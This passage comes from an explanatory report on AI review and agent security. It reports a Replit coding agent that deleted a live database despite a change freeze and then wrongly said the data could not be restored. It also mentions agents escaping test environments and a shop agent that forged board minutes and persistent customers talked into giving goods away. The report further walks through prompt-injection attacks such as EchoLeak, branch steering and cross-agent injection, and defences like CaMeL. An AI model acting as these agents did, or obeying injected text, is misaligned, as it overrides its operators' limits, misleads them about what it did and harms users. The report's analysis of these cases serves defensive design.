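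An ordinary case database search can show whether a cited case exists, so courts or law firms could automate that part of the check. A lawyer would still have to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. That takes longer, and a real case that doesn't support the argument looks less suspicious than one that can't be found.

### Do programmers still read the code they approve?

Software is probably the largest test of human review. The code-checking company Sonar surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for 2026 and found that AI accounted for 42% of the code they added to their projects. According to ITPro, 72% used AI tools every day. This wide use suggests that many programmers find the tools worth using despite their mistakes. But only 48% always checked AI-written code before adding it, even though 96% did not fully trust it. Sonar sells tools for this kind of checking,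 so it benefits from publicizing the problem.

Records of actual projects also show little human review. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer or agent proposes a change, and others can comment before someone accepts it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes proposed by agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Most of the recorded reviews came only from other AI agents, and people took part in reviewing about 16% of the changes.

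In projects with changes written by both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones, so the lack of human review isn't simply a decline in standards for AI. The reviews differed more in content. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a programmer may read an agent's work without commenting. Some proposed changes also never become part of the product.

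Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers only accepted code changes. Of 230 such changes written by AI agents for significant projects in May and early June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The median change by OpenAI's Codex was accepted within 11 minutes.

Programmers seem to be receiving more code than they can read. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers, found that median review time grew fivefold, 31% more changes went through without any review, and bugs per developer rose by 54%. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its comparison can't show how much of the change AI caused, but an overloaded team would take longer to review code and skip more reviews.

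Review can fail even when it looks careful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of tests for particular faults.

### Is a confirmation button oversight?

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If they ask often, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

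Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

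The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands (the next section covers such checks). But even if real users rejected clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of them.

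Nearly half of the people who use the agent from a command line have set up rules that let it run almost anything without asking for their approval.

Users behave very differently when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted. Some rejections probably concern taste rather than safety, but they show that people exercise judgment when the question is worth their time. When users must approve dozens of commands in an afternoon, the approvals mainly record who gave them.

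### What does effective review require?

Review works best when the reviewer is competent, has enough time, can check an answer faster than they could produce one, sees the evidence behind it, and is accountable for the result. Meeting one of these conditions may not help if another is missing. A lawyer who is accountable but rushed may skip the check, and a patient with plenty of time may not know what to look for.

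Seeing the evidence can help reviewers a lot. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, examined the slides themselves and also saw an image model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in only 12, by the study's strict definition.

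Another test gave a less favourable result, probably because the task was harder to judge by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. Such reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. This fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently.

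Showing the reviewer a source can make review less reliable if the source only seems to support the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, some doctors who had first answered correctly then saw a wrong answer from the model. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the model's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers need both a link to the source and time to read it closely.

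Operators can also direct reviewers' attention to doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors, again with errors in half the advice. One group saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured rating of each recommendation, which averaged ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. But the ratings would give false reassurance if the other models made the same mistake.

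An operator can measure a reviewer's miss rate by planting known mistakes in the work, and without them has to guess *d*. Planted mistakes may not make reviewers more attentive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each image.

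### Can review cost more than the model saves?

Suppose a person paid $60 an hour can do a task in 30 minutes, so it costs $30. A model does it for $1 but fails 20% of the time. A reviewer paid the same rate spends ten minutes on each result, catches 90% of the failures, and redoes those tasks by hand. The average cost is then $1 + $10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × $30 = $16.40, a saving of $13.60. Uncaught failures occur in 2% of tasks, so using the model saves money overall if each one costs less than $680. But if a proper review takes 25 minutes, the average cost is $31.40, which is more than doing the task by hand even if uncaught failures do no harm.

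The writer Philipp Dubach describes a randomized trial, published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown may no longer occur. The programmers' mistaken impression is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people whether AI helps.

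The person who saves time by using a model may also not be the one who reviews its output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. In an open-source project, a contributor can generate a change in minutes and leave a volunteer to check whether it works.

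A common argument is that people don't need to review everything equally. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system's doubtful answers were easier to identify. Buyers should therefore compare both the accuracy of each system and how much review it needs.

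Review can also add little expense or time when the model does the reviewing. At Penda, the model cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

Selective review saves money only if the unreviewed answers are either reliable or harmless when wrong. This is one reason to demand more reliability from agents with more autonomy. Selective review also doesn't reduce the size of each loss, so it can't make a use safe if one uncaught failure could ruin the firm.

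## Can the surrounding software contain an agent whose model can be fooled?

Reviewers miss mistakes, and no model resists every attack. Rather than rely on either, a developer can assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and build the surrounding software so that a hijacked model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. If ordinary software enforces this rule, it holds however persuasive the text is. Many of the limits that protect against attackers also reduce the damage from the model's own mistakes.

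### Which permissions are dangerous together?

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties of an agent that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The untrusted content can contain the attacker's instructions. An agent that lacks any one of these properties cannot be used to steal data this way. Developers can easily overlook a way to send data out. For example, a program that loads an image from the web can leak a secret by including it in the image's address.

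Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea from theft to other harmful actions. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices but has no access to secrets worth stealing, even though a malicious invoice could make it pay an attacker. The Rule of Two does cover this agent, because a payment system is sensitive and a payment changes something.

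An agent can sometimes use all three abilities at different times. For instance, it could research a topic on the open web, and the software could then permanently cut off its outside communication before opening the company's files. A web page may have hijacked the model by then, but the model can no longer send the files anywhere.

An email assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies has all three properties. Meta uses such an assistant as its main example and describes a way to remove each property.

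| What to remove | How the software does it | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It passes on mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers, such as new customers |
| Private data | It runs the assistant in an account with no real mail | Replies that draw on earlier messages, which is most of the assistant's value |
| Free sending | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the owner approves the draft | Unattended replies to everyone else |

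For most owners, the best permission to remove is the one to send mail freely, because the assistant can still search, summarize and draft. Sending to trusted recipients without approval is riskier than it looks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked assistant could write to a colleague in the owner's name and ask them to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. The owner can prevent this by reading each draft carefully before approving it, but the model could hide data in invisible characters, so the software should strip those before sending. The software should also stop the assistant from permanently deleting mail, since an attacker could use it to destroy messages even if it can't send data out.

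Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against false information in its answers. The rule also depends on the developer finding every way the agent can reach outside systems.

### How could an assistant that can't send email leak a secret?

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. It could not send email by itself, but in January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, later known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that let an outsider steal confidential data by emailing an employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that instructions in the email could make Copilot put the data into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software then loaded that address automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before Aim Security published it in June, and there was no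 evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A ban on automatically loading any address the model writes would have stopped EchoLeak most directly, and users would have lost little except images in their answers. Keeping outside email away from internal files would also have worked, but Copilot could then no longer combine the two in one answer. Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling outside text so that the model doesn't follow instructions in it, but this is weaker because a fooled model can ignore the label.

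Willison lists similar leaks in more than a dozen products and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This protects people who use one vendor's product as supplied. But someone who connects an email tool from one company to a web tool from another may recreate the trifecta, and neither company can prevent it.

### Designs that keep hostile text away from decisions

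Some jobs need all three abilities. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict how untrusted text can affect an agent's actions.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model pick the wrong action from the list, if the injection is in the request |
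| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the details of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the text that the reading model returns |
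| Code-then-execute | The model writes its plan as a program, which can call tools and other models | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its final reply | Affect the action that the request led to, but not the wording of the reply |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. If the agent is unprotected, instructions hidden in one malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can report only whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can still get the malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice.

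All six designs make the agent less flexible. A customer service agent built as an action selector can't help with any request its developers didn't foresee. A database agent that isn't allowed to read its results can't check whether they answer the question and search again if they don't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably secure with current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and combining several designs.

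### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working version of the code-then-execute design. Its name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". CaMeL would handle this as follows:

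1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the chat messages and stores them. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns Bob's address. Its answer must have the format of an email address.
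4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program calculates from the address carries these labels too.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that inspects the labels and either allows the action or blocks it.

Suppose an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to send them the company's customer list. The second model may be completely fooled, but it has no tools, and the program contains no code to send a customer list.

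An attacker could instead post a false address for Bob, and the program would run as planned and send the message to the attacker. The labels are meant to stop this kind of attack. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy against sending direct messages to an address from an untrusted source, which would block the message. It would also block the message if the address were genuine, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is right. The user would then have to supply Bob's address or relax the policy.

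### What does the protection cost?

Researchers often test such systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests covering office work, chat messages, bank payments and travel bookings. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), only two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks it should prevent. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's words.

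Later tests confirm the low attack success rate, but CaMeL left most ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system, SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had some reason to favour their own system, and adapting CaMeL to their software may have hurt its performance.

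Some of the measured security also comes from agents that stop too early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL avoided the attack but failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before ending with a message. An agent that does nothing can't carry out an injected instruction, so an attack success rate means little without the share of tasks completed.

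CaMeL has two drawbacks. One is that its planning model has to plan without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks with five models. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, even with all security policies switched off. The planning model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any output, so the researchers had to describe each tool's output format in advance. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points, which suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning.

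The other part of the protection comes from the policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. An operator who turns the policies off to get more work done may give up much of that protection.

AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show how much CaMeL helps the best models. On a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded without CaMeL and 0.5% succeeded with it, but GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence that stops nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks can still fail against an adaptive attacker. The better argument for CaMeL is its structure, since even a new kind of injection can't add a line to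 a finished program.

### What can an attacker still do?

CaMeL doesn't ensure that a summary is true. If the user asks for a summary of today's email, the second model has to read the attacker's message, which may cause it to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. The program does only what the user asked, but the user may then pay the wrong account. The hotel reviews are a milder example, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports the same result for a different system, which booked the right hotel but quoted reviews recommending another one. The policy allowed this because public reviews may legitimately reach the user.

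An attacker may also influence which part of a plan runs. If the program pays an invoice when the second model marks it as approved by a manager, a false approval in the text can trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose only among actions already in the program, so the danger depends on what those actions are.

CaMeL works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, as in "do what this email asks". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such tasks cannot be done with the two models kept apart, because the planning model would have to read the text to know which steps to take. In one rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user asked an agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. This kept the planning model from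 reading the file but gave the file's author control of the agent.

Protection can also fail when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents, all using CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never obeyed the instruction, but it put the summary into its request to a second agent that sent messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to its program to email the data to the outsider.

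### The successors to CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. In their tests, no attack succeeded, and the agents' task completion rate was only 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose a company's policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks for approval when the program reaches the disconnection, possibly after a long investigation. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and searches for one that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it shows the path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval step. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT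 sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Other successors try to complete more tasks. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* does about as well as CaMeL without needing a separate planning model. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL and a new system called ELBA both resisted all 105 injections, but ELBA completed more tasks under attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its system, RANDORI, has near-perfect security and completes as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Each team tested its own design, so the results need independent confirmation.

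Copying only part of CaMeL's design may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) applied CaMeL's principle only to the commands that agents type into a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, but a developer can't assume that a partial copy keeps CaMeL's guarantees.

All these results come from benchmarks, and the limits in widely used products tend to be simpler. After EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Claude Code's auto mode judges actions as the agent proposes them, so the agent can change its plan as it learns more, which CaMeL doesn't allow. But a check that relies on judgment can be wrong, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed, so it doesn't firmly limit what a successful attack can do.

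### Limiting accidental damage

The Replit deletion mentioned earlier happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the company's coding agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had instructed the model to freeze all changes, but the software still let the agent change the live data. No attacker was involved, so a filter for prompt injections would not have prevented the deletion.

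Giving the agent a separate database for development, and no access to the live one, would have prevented the deletion. Replit began adding this separation within days. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but the restoration feature worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. Operators should practise restoring their data before they need to, and shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether it can be done.

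Separating the databases follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires. Companies often violate it by letting an agent use an employee's login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. An agent that prepares sales reports needs to read sales figures but not change them, even if the employee it works for can do both.

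Some agents need to change live data, and their operators can limit the damage with caps and staged changes. Suppose an agent may alter at most 20 customer records an hour, and somebody checks its work every eight hours. If the check catches every problem, a faulty or hijacked agent can damage at most 160 records. If restoring each record from a backup costs $5, the worst loss is $800. This is the product *ρk* from Christiano's formula, and the operator can reduce it by lowering the cap or checking more often, without improving the model. A spending cap works the same way. An agent can make a change that affects every record in stages, first on a copy and then on a few live records, continuing only if the results are correct.

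Backups protect data only if the agent can't delete them too. They can't undo a payment or the leak of a secret, so for those the operator has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

### What do governments advise?

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the six, summarized the guidance as limiting agents' autonomy and adding layers of defence. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They say that until security methods mature, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

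One of its examples is a purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks this access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The company's records show a trusted agent doing its job, so the attack takes longer to discover.

The guidance recommends starting with little access and extending it in stages as an agent proves reliable. Operators should limit how much an agent can do in a given time, keep it from altering its own logs, and be able to return to an earlier version. A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers should decide which actions need approval, so that the agent can't classify a dangerous action as routine.

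Some of the agencies' advice is weaker than the rest. They suggest having several agents check each other's output, but similar models often make the same mistakes. Human approval has the problems described in the previous section. Firm restrictions on access don't depend on anyone's judgment during the task, so operators should start with those. The restriction to non-sensitive tasks would exclude most email assistants, even those that can only write drafts. That is a sensible default for a government department or a power company, but stricter than many small businesses need.

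The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards. In summer 2026, agents got out of test environments that were supposed to contain them, so boundaries need testing as much as models do. Operators can test them without finding a successful prompt injection, by giving a tester the agent's exact permissions and asking the tester to try to send a dummy secret outside the company, delete a live record and exceed the spending cap. If the tester succeeds at any of these, a hijacked model might too, even if it resists attacks well in benchmarks.

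## What happens when a model serves customers or spends money on its own?

Restricting a customer service agent's permissions limits what it can do, but it still has to deal with strangers. Some will ask honest questions and get wrong answers, while others will try to persuade it to give them a bargain. A single failure is usually affordable, but failures recur, and nobody reviews the agent's answers before customers act on them. Whether the agent is financially worthwhile depends on how much it can promise, refund or spend before somebody notices, and on who covers the loss.

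### Does a company have to honour what its chatbot tells a customer?

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused.

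Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline had failed in its duty to its customer to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

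The Air Canada decision is limited as evidence. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it did not produce, so a company that produced its contract might do better. Nobody established what kind of program the chatbot was, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it may not have used AI at all. The case is therefore evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but not about how often language models make them.

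One such mistake costs little, but a chatbot can repeat it to many customers. If 1,000 customers had relied on the same wrong answer and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about C$650,000.

### What if the customer can't get the loss back?

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In tests by two news organizations in 2024, it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers, limited the questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice.

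That disclaimer removed much of the reason to have the chatbot, because a business owner who must check every answer against the city's rules could just read the rules first. If an owner acted on a wrong answer, part of the loss would fall on people who had never used the chatbot, such as a waiter whose employer kept the tips. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

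Wrong answers about voting are even harder to put right, because someone who misses an election can't go back and vote in it. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common questions about the 2026 US midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

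The researchers used popular search phrases suggested by Google, word for word, so the questions were probably close to what voters ask. These results are interim, and the nonprofit planned a final report for early November. Gardner, its founder, argues that AI systems that get simple facts wrong should not supply them at all. Voters would then also lose the correct answers, which were the large majority.

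In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would direct people who asked about polling places or registration to a database kept by the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). This is a better remedy than a disclaimer or a ban because these questions have official answers that the software can look up, and the model only has to recognize the question. Some of the October answers may date from before this change.

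Errors in answers about elections are more serious because questions peaked on Election Day, when voters had the least time to discover a mistake. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.5% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting in a week it analysed. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a share above 5% on Election Day.

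Refusing to answer is safer than answering wrongly, but it leaves people without the information they asked for. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### A shop run by a model

Agents that handle money can lose it directly. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack, while people restocked the shelves.

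Claudius found unusual products quickly and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, which exposed them as well as Anthropic to its mistakes.

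Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic changed several things at once, so it can't say how much each contributed, but it thinks making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its stock list now showed what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase.

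A second agent, appointed as Claudius's chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them.

Customers who wanted to cause trouble still could. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

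Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, the first version of Claudius resisted a handful of customers but gave in when it had nearly 70. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also gave away a PlayStation 5, and the business went more than $1,000 into the red. The second version, with the newer model and the chief executive agent, rejected such requests until a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended all profit-making. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

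Anthropic suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions because its conversation history was so long, and said this version had fewer safeguards than the company's commercial products. The reporters were also playing, with their employer's approval, whereas real customers would risk being banned or prosecuted. But the reporters needed no technical skill, only persistence and a plausible document. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the forged minutes from working, however the model responded to them.

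### Do newer models make money?

Stronger models have not yet made AI-run businesses profitable. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that began on 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Another model's business, which printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

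Models have also done badly in trials longer than 77 hours, a period in which few human founders would turn a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes as short of customers and losing money fast.

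Unlike the losses at the Wall Street Journal, these didn't require anyone to trick the agents. In the earlier formula, the benefit *v* was too small to cover the costs, which could happen even with a model that never made a mistake. Spending limits keep such a loss small but can't turn it into a profit. Companies have a better chance when they give an agent a narrow job in a business that already has customers.

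### Customer service at scale

Customer service is the largest job of that kind, but the best-measured results come from tools that help human staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced a tool that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. A person decided whether to send each reply, so the study didn't measure how the model performs when it answers alone.

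Most figures on models that serve customers or spend money on their own come from companies with an interest in how the figures look. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach one. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million.

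The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot that, by its own account, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologized and let the staff keep their jobs. By contrast, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI customer service agents, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

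None of these cases gives an error rate. Even a high resolution rate can mislead, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat looks much like one whose problem is solved. In a 2025 survey of more than 20,000 consumers by Qualtrics, which sells customer-satisfaction software, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the failure rate for AI use in general. A company can test its own agent more directly by counting how many customers contact it again about the same problem within a week, and by having people audit a random sample of refunds. Refunds are worth auditing because charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in the airline tests described earlier.

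Klarna's experience suggests that an agent can pay for itself on routine questions but fail on harder ones. If so, the savings depend on keeping enough staff to handle the harder ones, and a company that counts its whole payroll as saved will overestimate them.

### How do payment networks limit an agent's purchases?

An agent that shops for a consumer needs a way to pay. If it has the consumer's card number, anyone who hijacks it can spend up to the card's limit at any shop. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced an alternative in which the network replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent. The cardholder can set conditions such as a spending limit. The payment company Stripe uses a similar method in the system it developed with OpenAI, where each token is restricted to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time.

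Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds a signed record of what the customer wanted. If the customer is present, they approve the final basket and price. Otherwise, they sign instructions in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 when sales open. The signatures are meant to show afterwards whether the agent followed its instructions.

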